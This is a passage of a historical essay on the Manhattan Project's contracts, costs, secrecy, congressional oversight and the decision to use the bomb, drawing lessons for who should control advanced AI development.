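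Bush's system was good at starting research, but a bomb also required factories. On 17 June 1942 the scientific committees sent Roosevelt a report urging him to build full-scale plants immediately. Nobody knew which process would work best, so the committees wanted to start all the promising ones at once and skip the usual pilot plants, according to Time's *Atomic Age*. Roosevelt agreed. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge of the plutonium work that month, and in August it set up the Manhattan Engineer District to run the whole programme. General Leslie Groves, who had just overseen the construction of the Pentagon, took command in September. From then on the District operated much like a large construction company, buying sites, hiring contractors, ordering materials and building towns, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

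### Who ran the plants, and what they were paid

The two materials needed separate plants. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, and Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. Both sent their product to Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists and engineers had begun to gather in early 1943 to design the bomb (Jones 1985, *Manhattan*, the Army's official history).

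The government owned all five facilities in the table below and bore the financial risk of failure. The costs come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which takes them from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson.

| Facility | Purpose | Operator | Payment | Cost to end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium by forcing it through fine barriers as a gas | Union Carbide, through a subsidiary | Costs plus a fixed fee | $512 million |
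| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium with powerful magnets | Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak | Costs plus a fixed fee | $478 million |
| Clinton Laboratories, Oak Ridge | Making plutonium on a small scale | University of Chicago | Costs, without profit | $27 million |
| Hanford | Making plutonium on a large scale | DuPont | Costs plus one dollar | $390 million |
| Los Alamos | Designing and assembling the bombs | University of California | Costs, without profit | $74 million |

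Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government reimburses what the contractor spends and adds a fee agreed in advance. The contractor earns no more by overspending, so it has no reason to inflate its costs, but it has little reason to economise either. These contracts suited plants that nobody had built before, because no company could have quoted a sensible price for building them.

In 1940 DuPont had already signed a similar contract to build and run a government ordnance plant in Morgantown, West Virginia. The government also promised to cover the company's losses and liabilities. Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2003) calls this indemnity extremely broad but apparently not unusual for its time.

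Los Alamos was the most unusual of the five. The University of California employed the staff and bought supplies, but its administrators had almost no part in directing the research. The Army ran the surrounding post, and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, answered to Groves.

Smaller suppliers could get different terms. For example, the District bought uranium hexafluoride, the gas that K-25 needed, from the Harshaw Chemical Company of Cleveland. The Army used emergency war powers to negotiate the contract (included in Williams, 1994) without open bidding in 1944. Harshaw provided the building and the workers, while the government supplied the uranium and owned the equipment that Harshaw acquired on its behalf. The government paid 95 cents or $1.35 per pound of product, depending on the raw material, and could raise or lower production as it liked.

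Harshaw was not entitled to payment for material that failed to meet the specification, so it carried some of the risk of poor work. DuPont accepted no comparable risk at Hanford. The difference makes sense because Harshaw was running a chemical process on a modest scale, while DuPont was trying to make a new element in pound quantities.

### How DuPont came to build Hanford

The Army wanted DuPont because the company designed and built its own plants and had done emergency work for the government before. During the First World War, it built an explosives factory near Nashville that could produce 900,000 pounds of smokeless powder a day, along with a town for 30,000 workers, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*.

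The best record of the agreement is a text that the government, DuPont and the University of Chicago agreed on in September 1943, shortly before they signed the formal contract. It appears in the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. In August and September 1942, DuPont had lent chemical engineers to the university for work that the Army described only as having great military importance. On 3 October, DuPont agreed to help design a plutonium separation plant, although it did not know what process would feed the plant or what the overall project was for. It learned both around the end of the month, when Groves began asking it to take on full-scale plutonium production.

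DuPont's executives did not want the job. The team they sent to Chicago found "no apparent fatal obstacles" but grave difficulties, and the executives thought regular production in 1945 was unlikely. According to the Nuclear Museum, Walter Carpenter, the company's president, later called the assignment "about equivalent to perpetual motion".

DuPont also suggested that the government compare plutonium with the other routes to a bomb before committing. The government borrowed three DuPont employees for a five-member reviewing committee under W. K. Lewis, a chemical engineer. According to *Metallurgical Project in 1942*, one of the other two members fell ill, so DuPont employees were three of the four working members. Two of them, Crawford Greenewalt and Roger Williams, later held senior positions in the company's plutonium work. DuPont's majority would look like a serious conflict of interest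 if the company had been seeking the contract, but it was trying to avoid it, so the likelier bias was against plutonium. The government still asked DuPont again after the committee reported.

Groves sent DuPont a letter of intent on 1 December 1942. The next day Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. On 21 December DuPont signed a letter contract, a short agreement that let work begin before the two sides had settled the formal terms.

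### One dollar, no patents and no liability

DuPont made large profits from munitions in the First World War, and critics later called it one of the "merchants of death". Its leaders feared the same accusation again, so they refused to profit from Hanford. They set the fee at one dollar, and any other profit would go back to the government. Groves writes in his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, that the fee was for purely legal reasons.

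Carpenter also insisted that DuPont receive no patent rights, though the patents might have been worth a great deal if nuclear power became an industry. DuPont did not intend to stay in atomic weapons after the war, and owning the key patents would have made its refusal of profit look insincere.

The government wanted the patents because they offered another way to control the technology. By the start of 1947, its patent officers had recorded 5,600 separate inventions and approved about 2,100 secret patent applications, according to historian Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). A company that held a few of the patents could have sued or blocked other contractors, so public ownership made it easier to share inventions between sites and to change operators later.

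DuPont gave up profit and patents, and in return the government protected it from almost every loss. According to the 1943 memorandum, DuPont wanted this protection because an accident could kill or injure people over a wide area. If cooling water stopped flowing through a pile for a few seconds and the safety devices failed, uranium could burn and release a cloud of radioactive smoke. DuPont promised to work as safely as its judgement allowed but refused responsibility for the results, including its employees' mistakes, and the government accepted that responsibility instead.

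Much of the memorandum reads like a warning that DuPont wanted on file. It lists many possible failures and repeatedly mentions the company's inexperience in nuclear physics, which would have helped DuPont in a later lawsuit or investigation. But the dangers were real, and the bargain was reasonable because DuPont would earn only one dollar from the project and so had no financial reason to risk its entire business on it.

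DuPont then made sure that the government could keep its promise. At the company's request, Bush sent Roosevelt a letter saying that the United States would assume the unusual hazards, and DuPont kept a copy with the president's initials on it. The company also asked for proof of the Army's legal authority. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, recalled that the Army checked and found it lacked the authority to satisfy DuPont (*General Kenneth Nichols's Interview Part 3*, Voices of the Manhattan Project). The under secretary of war did not formally delegate the secretary's war powers to Groves until 17 April 1944, almost two years after the Army took over.

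This caution was sensible, because an indemnity can matter long after the work ends. DuPont and the government were still in court in 2002 over the similar clause in the Morgantown contract. According to Senior Judge Turner's opinion, the company alleged that the government had wrongly refused to cover environmental costs at the site that arose under a law passed after the two sides signed the contract.

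### Who decided what at Hanford

The five decision rights that matter for AI all have rough equivalents at Hanford.

| Right over an AI model | Equivalent at Hanford | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| What to train | Which process to use and how many piles to build | Army, with advice from DuPont and the University of Chicago |
| Where the weights are held | Where to put the plant and keep the plutonium | Army |
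| Who gets access | Who may know about the work and who receives the plutonium | Army |
| When to release | Whether and when to use the plutonium in a weapon | Government |
| Who receives the profit | Who gets the fee, the patents and the product | Government, apart from DuPont's one dollar |

The Army decided how many piles to build, though a schedule from DuPont probably influenced the decision a lot. The original plan was for four. The Army chose a batch size of about 15 to 18 kilograms of plutonium, which it said military use required, and DuPont drew up a tentative schedule showing how soon one, two, three or four piles could produce such batches. The Army's contracting officer then ordered three piles, which DuPont estimated would make about 450 grams a day, or one batch every five to six weeks.

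The government also picked the site and supplied the uranium metal. DuPont only had to deliver whatever plutonium it managed to make, on site and to an agreed specification, and the government then took full responsibility for it. The company stated that it did not know how much plutonium a weapon would need or whether the weapon would work, and it expressed no opinion on either. An AI company in the same position would train a model on government premises, hand over the weights and have no say in what happened next.

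According to the Department of Energy, DuPont "from the first insisted upon complete control". This is consistent with the table because it refers to how the company carried out the work. DuPont managed the detailed design, construction and operation of the plant, and the university scientists had to accept a subordinate role, which they resented at first. Groves and Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory, liked having one organisation in charge because it spared them most of the coordination.

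DuPont needed the University of Chicago's agreement before acting on any major technical decision, a limit the company itself wanted. According to the Manhattan District's internal history, the scientists approved every design feature of the smaller plutonium plant at Oak Ridge because DuPont was reluctant to take responsibility for the design. DuPont therefore had authority over the engineering without having to vouch for the physics, and the government paid for any mistakes by the company or the university.

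Rosenbacke and colleagues object that no structure today connects the parties who can build AI systems, check them and stop them. At Hanford, a contract connected these roles. DuPont built the plant, the university reviewed its technical decisions, and the Army could order changes or end the work. But all three had the same goal and the same source of funding. The university could catch engineering errors, but its review was no substitute for an independent judgement about whether to build a bomb.

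The contract also gave DuPont very little public power. The company employed thousands of people on the state's behalf, but officials kept control of the decisions that would affect the rest of the world. Cordelli's objection to privatisation therefore mostly does not apply to Hanford, because it concerns private bodies that exercise authority that belongs to the public.

DuPont had one form of power that the table leaves out, the ability to refuse. Groves had told its executives that no other company was capable of the task and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer, which left the government in a poor position to bargain. Emergency laws might have allowed the government to compel the company, but it is hard to force engineers to invent something well. DuPont used its leverage mainly to avoid blame, but a company more interested in money or influence could have asked for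 much more.

### Money, people and time

The project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, or about $30 billion in 2012 dollars by Wellerstein's conversion. Atomic Archive puts the cost at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, but that figure probably includes some later spending.

Oak Ridge accounted for 63% of the project's spending and Hanford for 21%. Another 5% went to raw and special materials, mostly uranium. Los Alamos, the focus of most popular accounts, received only 4%, and research elsewhere received another 4%. The remaining 3% covered government overhead and the plants for heavy water, a possible alternative to graphite in the reactors. About 73% of the total was spent on "plant", which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off purchases, and the rest on operations.

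He concludes that building the bomb was arguably more a matter of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer made a similar point to Congress in 1945, when he criticised scientists, including himself, for tending to claim that they had done the job with their own hands. The division of costs supports both of them, although cost is a poor measure of importance, since Los Alamos accounted for a small share of the spending but the bomb could not have been built without its work.

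Around 130,000 people worked on the project, according to Wellerstein, or nearly one in every thousand Americans. This figure is best understood as a peak, because many more people passed through over the whole war. At Hanford alone, the construction force reached 45,000. DuPont and the Army built a temporary camp there for up to 51,000 people and permanent housing for up to 17,500 at nearby Richland.

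The first test took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, about 37 months after the Army took charge in June 1942 and less than 31 months after DuPont signed its letter contract for Hanford. Counting from June 1942 understates how long the work took, because the Army inherited more than three years of fission research, much of it from universities.

### What each side supplied

An ordinary company could not have carried out the project alone, even with the scientists and the money, because it could not force unwilling landowners to sell, as the government could. Hanford needed about 620 square miles of land, with no town of more than 1,000 people within twenty miles of the production area. The government bought 220 of those square miles and leased the rest to keep people out.

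The government could also give the project priority over other buyers. Steel, copper and machinery were scarce in wartime, and suppliers filled orders according to official priority ratings. The Nuclear Museum notes that Groves obtained an AAA rating, which put his orders ahead of almost everyone else's.

The government backed secrecy with criminal law. Harshaw's contract stated that disclosing information about the work could lead to prosecution, and its subcontractors were bound in the same way. At Hanford, engineers learned what they had to do but not why, and construction workers knew nothing about the purpose of the work. All three parties to the 1943 memorandum agreed that extreme secrecy had slowed the work and lowered its quality, and would continue to do so.

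The state was also the only customer. Plutonium had no market in 1943, so no private investor could have expected to recover the cost of Hanford. The government promised to pay whether or not the plant worked, and it could afford to back several methods at once. It built both K-25 and Y-12 to enrich uranium, where a business would normally have picked one, and together they cost $990 million, more than half the project's budget. It spent another $27 million on heavy-water plants as a backup that the project hardly used.

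The companies mainly supplied experience in turning laboratory processes into working factories. By September 1943 the world's stock of plutonium was about four-millionths of a pound, and Hanford was meant to make about a pound a day. In October 1942 several people at the Chicago laboratory told Groves they could design and build the plutonium plant themselves if he gave them 50 to 100 junior engineers and draftsmen. He thought this was absurd, according to another passage of his memoir on Isegoria. Groves had his own decisions to defend, but the size of the eventual workforce suggests that he was right.

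DuPont's engineers also left more room for error than many of the physicists thought necessary. The memorandum mentions a risk that by-products could "poison" a pile by absorbing too many neutrons. When the first large pile at Hanford started up in September 1944, one of these by-products, xenon, stopped the reaction within hours. The engineers had designed the pile with extra channels for uranium, and filling them added enough reactivity to keep it running. Without the extra channels, the project might have lost many months.

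The Army could own a plant like this but had no staff who could run it. In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement and promised to stay only until 31 October 1946. The secretary of war pleaded with Carpenter to continue, but he declined, and General Electric took over. When the government wanted a new generation of reactors in 1950, it went back to DuPont, whose leaders demanded full responsibility for design and construction and a letter from President Truman confirming that the work was vital to national security. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont took the job for another fee of one dollar.

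## Who authorised the Manhattan Project, and who could check it?

President Roosevelt authorised the Manhattan Project, and he was an elected leader fighting a war that Congress had declared. But hardly anyone outside his administration could check what the project was doing. Most members of Congress did not know what it was for, and the scientists who understood it best had no reliable way to reach the president.

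### The president's approval

Roosevelt made the main decisions in private. In October 1941 he limited discussion of atomic policy to six people: himself, the vice president, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall, Vannevar Bush and Bush's deputy, James Conant. On 28 December 1942 he approved the full-scale plants after receiving a report from Bush. According to the Department of Energy, the report itemised about $500 million of spending, roughly a quarter of what the government eventually invested.

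Much of what historians know about these meetings comes from the official history by Hewlett and Anderson, who had access to classified files. But officials of the agency that took over the bomb programme could modify the text, according to The President and the Bomb's *Hewlett and Anderson 1962*. Readers should treat the history as a "first draft". It is better evidence of who attended a meeting than of whether others should have been there.

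As commander-in-chief, Roosevelt could order the Army to develop a weapon, but he needed Congress to fund it, because the US Constitution lets the government spend only money that Congress has appropriated by law.

### Money without an explanation

Congress appropriated the money without knowing what most of it was for. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) told Stimson that the money came from the budget of the Army Corps of Engineers and from "Expediting Production", a broad heading that Patterson supervised as under secretary of war. He and Marshall had described the project to a House subcommittee only in general terms, in closed sessions and off the record.

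By early 1944 the sums were too large to pass unnoticed. Stimson, Marshall and Bush told three leaders of the House about the bomb in February and four senators in June, though Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the total at eight legislators, not seven. Congress then authorised $800 million for the project that year through an innocuous clause. According to the National Constitution Center's *On This Day, FDR Approves Funding the Manhattan Project*, the leaders told other members that such funds were part of the war effort and not to be questioned.

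Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee that looked for waste in defence spending, came close to investigating the project. In June 1943 his committee began asking about land near Pasco, Washington, that the Army wanted for Hanford. Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it, according to OSTI's *Harry Truman*. The committee later decided to visit the site anyway, but the War Department refused to allow it. Stimson complained in his diary that Truman was a nuisance.

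Albert Engel, a congressman on the military appropriations subcommittee, was harder to put off. In early 1944 Patterson had talked him out of visiting a site. In February 1945 Patterson told another subcommittee that the project had already spent $1.2 billion, and declined to answer several of its questions. Engel then threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of what the Army had spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested letting two senators and two congressmen of outstanding discretion see the two main plants. In May a few House members toured Oak Ridge.

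Engel's persistence shows that Congress still had some leverage, because the Army needed its votes. But he was looking for wasted money, and he could hardly have asked whether the country needed an atomic bomb when he did not know that anyone was building one. The seven leaders had been told about the bomb, and their agreement gave the project some legitimacy. They mostly had to trust what Stimson told them, though, because they could not consult their staff, outside experts or most of their colleagues.

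The secrecy kept information from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing details of the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence while the Army was refusing to tell Engel what the project was for. Aftergood (2014) notes that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, and that its methods, including "black" budgets and minimal notice to Congress, became a template for later secret programmes.

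### Britain's consent

Britain had a formal say over the bomb that Congress lacked. British scientists had done important early research, but Britain could not afford a full programme while fighting for its survival and reluctantly accepted American leadership. In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that their countries would not use the bomb against each other, and that neither would use it against third parties or share information about it with them without the other's consent. They also set up a committee of American, British and Canadian officials. On 4 July 1945 the British representative told the committee that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan.

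Britain's consent came from very few people. Churchill did not ask Parliament and told most of his ministers little or nothing. He approved readily, so it is hard to know what would have happened if he had objected. Canada had a seat on the committee but no veto. Britain's formal position was still stronger than that of the allies in Belfield's proposed AI project, who would have no veto.

### Preparing to use the bomb

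Truman became president when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. He learned the full scope of the project on 25 April, when Stimson and Groves briefed him. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) collects the documents from that meeting. In his report, Groves expected the first weapon to be ready around 1 August and wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Truman therefore had about three months to understand a programme that had been running for years and decide whether to change its plans.

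Stimson set up an advisory group, the Interim Committee, to consider the bomb and what should follow it. Its members included Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, officials from the Navy and State Department, and James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state. Four project scientists advised it: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother.

On 31 May the committee spent much of its time on how to use the bomb and very little on whether to use it. Participants later recalled discussing a harmless demonstration over lunch. The members wanted the greatest psychological effect and agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Burr notes that the historian Barton Bernstein calls this an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, because those houses would contain families. Two days earlier, Marshall had worried about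 the "opprobrium" that careless use of such a weapon could bring.

The next day the committee heard from executives of four contractors, including Walter Carpenter of DuPont, according to the Department of Energy. It wanted to know how long the Soviet Union would need to build similar plants. The companies therefore had a hearing before the committee, while no sitting member of Congress did. That day the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* records that the committee repeated this advice on 21 June. Ralph Bard, the Navy's representative, changed his mind a few days later and wrote a memorandum asking for a warning.

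Historians disagree about how much Truman decided. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that he made a real choice between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Bernstein thinks he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris describes his decision as one "not to override previous plans". Truman supported Stimson in removing Kyoto from the list of targets, but the National Security Archive (2017) finds that he later claimed more responsibility for the basic decision than the record supports.

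The bombing order fits Norris's description best. General Thomas Handy sent it on 25 July with the approval of Stimson and Marshall, instructing the air force to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and others as they became ready. Truman had the authority to stop the bombing, but nobody had to ask him again before the attack on Nagasaki on 9 August. The next day he ordered that there be no more atomic attacks without his express permission.

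### What the scientists asked for

A scientist who objected to the project could leave it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, did so at the end of 1944, after he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb. He had joined because he feared a German weapon. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He is the only scientist known to have resigned from the project for reasons of conscience. According to CERN Courier, few others at the laboratory questioned whether to continue, though Germany was close to defeat and the scientists knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

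The scientists in Chicago tried to change the policy from inside. On 2 June 1945 Arthur Compton briefed them on the Interim Committee's findings, and a group under the physicist James Franck wrote a reply within days. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argues that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because other countries already knew the basic science and would probably find uranium. It estimated that they might overcome the American lead in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the lower estimate was about right.

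Franck and colleagues argued that if international control was possible, a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries distrust an American proposal to ban the same weapon. They therefore suggested demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island, in front of representatives from the Allied countries. The United States could still use it on Japan afterwards if those countries and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. If international control was not possible, they thought an early attack would be even worse, because it would start an arms race sooner than necessary.

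The Franck Report is unusual among the documents of 1945 because it treats public consent as part of the decision. Franck and colleagues doubted that Americans would support the bomb's use if they understood its effects, and wanted other nations to share responsibility for the choice. They also wrote that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone". A military censor softened that phrase and blotted out another sentence. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, calls the report a classic of the nuclear age, but it had little influence on the government at the time. It is unclear whether Stimson read it, and there is no evidence that Truman did.

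The committee's four scientific advisers rejected a demonstration. The Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, but felt an obligation to save American lives. The panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (quoted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). Its objection to a demonstration was serious, because a failed test in front of Japanese observers might have encouraged Japan to fight on. But the panel disclaimed any special competence in political and military questions, and both its members and Franck's group knew little about Japan's willingness to surrender. The people with information about Japan never properly debated the question with the people who understood the bomb's long-term consequences.

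In July Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt six years earlier, tried to reach Truman directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 colleagues accepted that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight, but asked Truman not to allow them unless the United States had published detailed terms for Japan and Japan had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities himself before deciding.

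Around the same time, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to poll its scientists. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) lists the five options and the results.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest, with the fewest American military casualties | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
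| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Either side can cite this poll. The first three options all allowed full military use, at least as a last resort, and together they received 87% of the votes. But 72% chose the second or third option, both of which gave Japan another chance to surrender first. Only 15% chose the option closest to what the government did. The wording was also ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean anything from an explosion over an empty area to an attack on a naval base. The poll was incomplete as well, since about two-thirds of the eligible academic staff voted and Daniels did not poll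 the patent division or the Argonne laboratory.

Neither the petition nor the poll reached Truman before Hiroshima. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it through Groves's deputy to Groves. Groves held it until August, when Truman and Stimson were still in Europe. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither man saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Groves had already been looking for evidence against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* (1945) includes a note from Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, about a conversation with Szilard two years earlier. The archive that holds the petition also contains lists sorting its signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates their jobs ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, reasonably infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

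The general whose project the 70 scientists were questioning controlled whether their petition reached Truman. That was a problem even though Truman had no duty to follow their advice and might well have read the petition and used the bomb anyway.

### The people who bore the costs

The project also harmed people who had no part in these arguments. The Army moved about 3,000 people off the land for Oak Ridge, some with only a few weeks' notice, and about 1,500 from the towns and farms around Hanford. The Wanapum, a Native American people, lost access to fishing grounds along the Columbia River. At Los Alamos the government took land from mostly Hispanic homesteaders, and in 2004 Congress created a $10 million fund to settle claims that they had been underpaid. Landowners could dispute the price in court but could not find out why the Army wanted their homes. Compulsory purchase was common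 in wartime, so the removals are troubling mainly for their speed and poor compensation.

The handling of the fallout is harder to defend. The Army had monitors and an evacuation plan ready for the first bomb test in New Mexico in July 1945, but it did not warn the people living nearby, and afterwards it announced that an ammunition store had exploded. Families went on drinking rainwater from cisterns and milk from local cows without knowing that either might be contaminated. Hanford released radioactive iodine into the air from late 1944, and the government did not publish detailed records of the releases until 1986. The main federal compensation law, passed in 1990, left out people downwind of the New Mexico test. Nora Wendl criticised the government's failure to recognise them in a June 2024 essay that Bunk lists, and Congress included them in July 2025.

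In the worst cases, doctors working for the project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between April 1945 and July 1947. They wanted to learn how quickly the body excretes it, so that they could use urine tests to estimate how much a worker had absorbed. The first patient was Ebb Cade, a Black construction worker recovering from a car accident at Oak Ridge. A presidential advisory committee concluded in 1995 that the doctors had not expected the injections to benefit the patients and, with one possible exception, had not obtained their informed consent.

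The plutonium injections had a research purpose, since thousands of people were handling a new and dangerous material. But the word "plutonium" was itself secret, so doctors could not have told patients what they were injecting, and the experiment should not have gone ahead. It did, and secrecy protected the people responsible. In 1947 an official told staff to withhold documents about human experiments that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits, concerns unrelated to keeping an enemy from learning how to build a bomb.

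Secrecy also distorted what Congress heard after the war. In *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project*, Kaplan (2023) uses declassified documents to argue that Groves misled Congress and the public about radiation, first through ignorance, then denial, and finally deliberate deception. In late 1945 Groves told senators he understood from doctors that death from radiation was very pleasant.

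### From the Army to a civilian commission

The Interim Committee secretly planned the first bill to replace the wartime arrangement. Its sponsors introduced it as the May-Johnson bill in October 1945, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. The bill would have created a commission with sweeping powers over atomic research, allowed serving military officers to hold senior posts, and set severe penalties for security breaches. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed these powers to prevent misuse. According to the Department of Energy, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found the bill acceptable, but many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge did not.

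Scientists who had followed the Army's secrecy rules for years now went to Washington to lobby against the bill, which they feared would leave the military in control and make ordinary research a crime. They gave interviews, briefed congressmen and founded a national federation. The House committee had planned a single day of hearings, but the protests forced it to hold another. In the Senate, Brien McMahon of Connecticut chaired the new Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), which began hearings in November. In December he introduced a rival bill that proposed a commission of full-time civilians.

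McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It replaced the wartime arrangement with four main rules.

1. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the project. The president appointed its five members, and the Senate had to confirm them.
2. A Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives oversaw the commission, which had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".
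3. The government owned all material that could fuel a bomb, and nearly every plant that could make it. Contractors went on running the plants.
4. Information about nuclear weapons and materials was secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission released it. The law called this information "restricted data".

The fourth rule provided less openness than the scientists had wanted. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while the Senate was revising the bill, and the senators tightened its controls on information. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, describes how a wartime practice that began partly as scientists' voluntary self-censorship became a permanent legal system. The law gave a congressional committee much better access to the programme but left the public dependent on what that committee and the commission chose to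 reveal.

The difference showed in 1949, when the government considered building a hydrogen bomb. The commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. McMahon, by then chairman of the Joint Committee, pressed Truman to go ahead, and Truman did so in January 1950. The public heard little of the argument until it was nearly over. But the opponents had official positions and a legal right to advise, so no general could keep their views from higher officials.

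Private companies gained a larger role in 1954, when a new Atomic Energy Act let them own and operate reactors under licence. Weapons stayed under government control, and companies could not own nuclear fuel until 1964. The commission now had to promote the nuclear industry while regulating its safety. Critics thought one agency could not do both jobs properly, and Congress gave them to separate agencies in 1974. The joint committee lost its powers a few years later, after similar complaints that it had grown too close to the industry it oversaw.

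### Can a later law make the project legitimate?

Congress can approve some government actions after the fact, and American courts generally treat that approval as valid. By 1946 Congress had learned what the Manhattan Project was, debated the subject for months and created a permanent successor. Arguably, this amounted to the public consent that wartime secrecy had prevented.

The argument works fairly well for the decision to build the plants and keep them running. Voters could punish legislators who supported the new commission, and Congress could have closed Oak Ridge or Hanford. But Congress had less freedom than it would have had in 1942, because the money had been spent, other countries knew that the bomb worked, and closing the plants would not have undone either.

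It works badly for anything Congress did not know about. Legislators in 1946 had never heard of the plutonium injections and had poor information about fallout, so they cannot have approved either. Because the Quebec Agreement with Britain was secret, most of them also did not realise that they were damaging it when their new law cut off nearly all exchange of atomic information with Britain. McMahon later said that he would have treated the British differently if he had known about the agreement. When congressional leaders learned of Britain's veto in 1947, they were furious, and the government persuaded Britain to give it up in January 1948.

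Congress also could not, by anything it passed in 1946, give consent on behalf of people it did not represent, including the dead in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Defenders of the bombings reply that countries at war never ask the enemy's civilians for permission, and that the bomb may have saved lives by ending the war sooner. Those arguments concern whether the bombings were justified, which depends on the laws of war and on what else might have ended the fighting. An attack could be justified on those grounds without its victims having authorised it.

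The strongest part of the defence is the fear of a German bomb. In 1942 nobody in Washington knew how far Germany had got, and an open debate in Congress would have revealed to Hitler what the Americans were attempting. Voters had elected Roosevelt to make this kind of decision. Those facts justify hiding the project's purpose from the public, and probably from most of Congress, in its early years.

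These reasons justify much less by the end. Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, as the Department of Energy notes. The project had lost its original purpose, and its plants had not yet produced enough material for a weapon. This would have been a natural time for Roosevelt to ask the congressional leaders whether they still agreed. Instead, the work sped up with Japan as the target, while Patterson was still trying to satisfy Engel with a list of Army spending on roads.

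## Is the Manhattan Project the right precedent for AI?

The Manhattan Project is a useful precedent for some questions about AI and a misleading one for others. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works tend to start from the same similarities: both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, affect the balance of power between countries and could cause global harm. Many also note large differences, including the leading role of private companies in AI. A difference can invalidate one lesson without affecting another, so it is worth judging each lesson separately.

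### Who started the work and who paid for it

The US government started the full-scale bomb project, financed it and owned the result. Poneman (2024) points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that with AI, the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are in the private sector. The prospect of an enormous market attracts these private actors. Poneman cites, with caution, an estimate of $14 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the world's annual economic output.

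The argument that the state has to lead because nobody else will is weaker for AI than it was for the atomic bomb. It was a good argument in 1942, when plutonium had no market and no company would have built Hanford as an investment. AI companies already have customers and investors, and would keep developing AI if the government did nothing.

The link between payment and control still matters. The Army could decide how many reactors to build at Hanford and take all the plutonium because it paid for everything. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) observes that the government planned, scheduled and coordinated the work even where companies carried it out, and that nobody in Washington does this for AI. A government that has not paid for a model needs another source of decision rights, such as legislation or its bargaining power as a customer.

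The Genesis Mission, the federal AI-for-science programme, illustrates the change. A commentary in the South China Morning Post argues that the United States has gone from "sovereign owner" to "mere tenant". CAFE, a legal-affairs site, contrasts a government-owned bomb, built to win a war Congress had declared, with a platform whose commercial terms were still undecided at launch.

### The size of the spending

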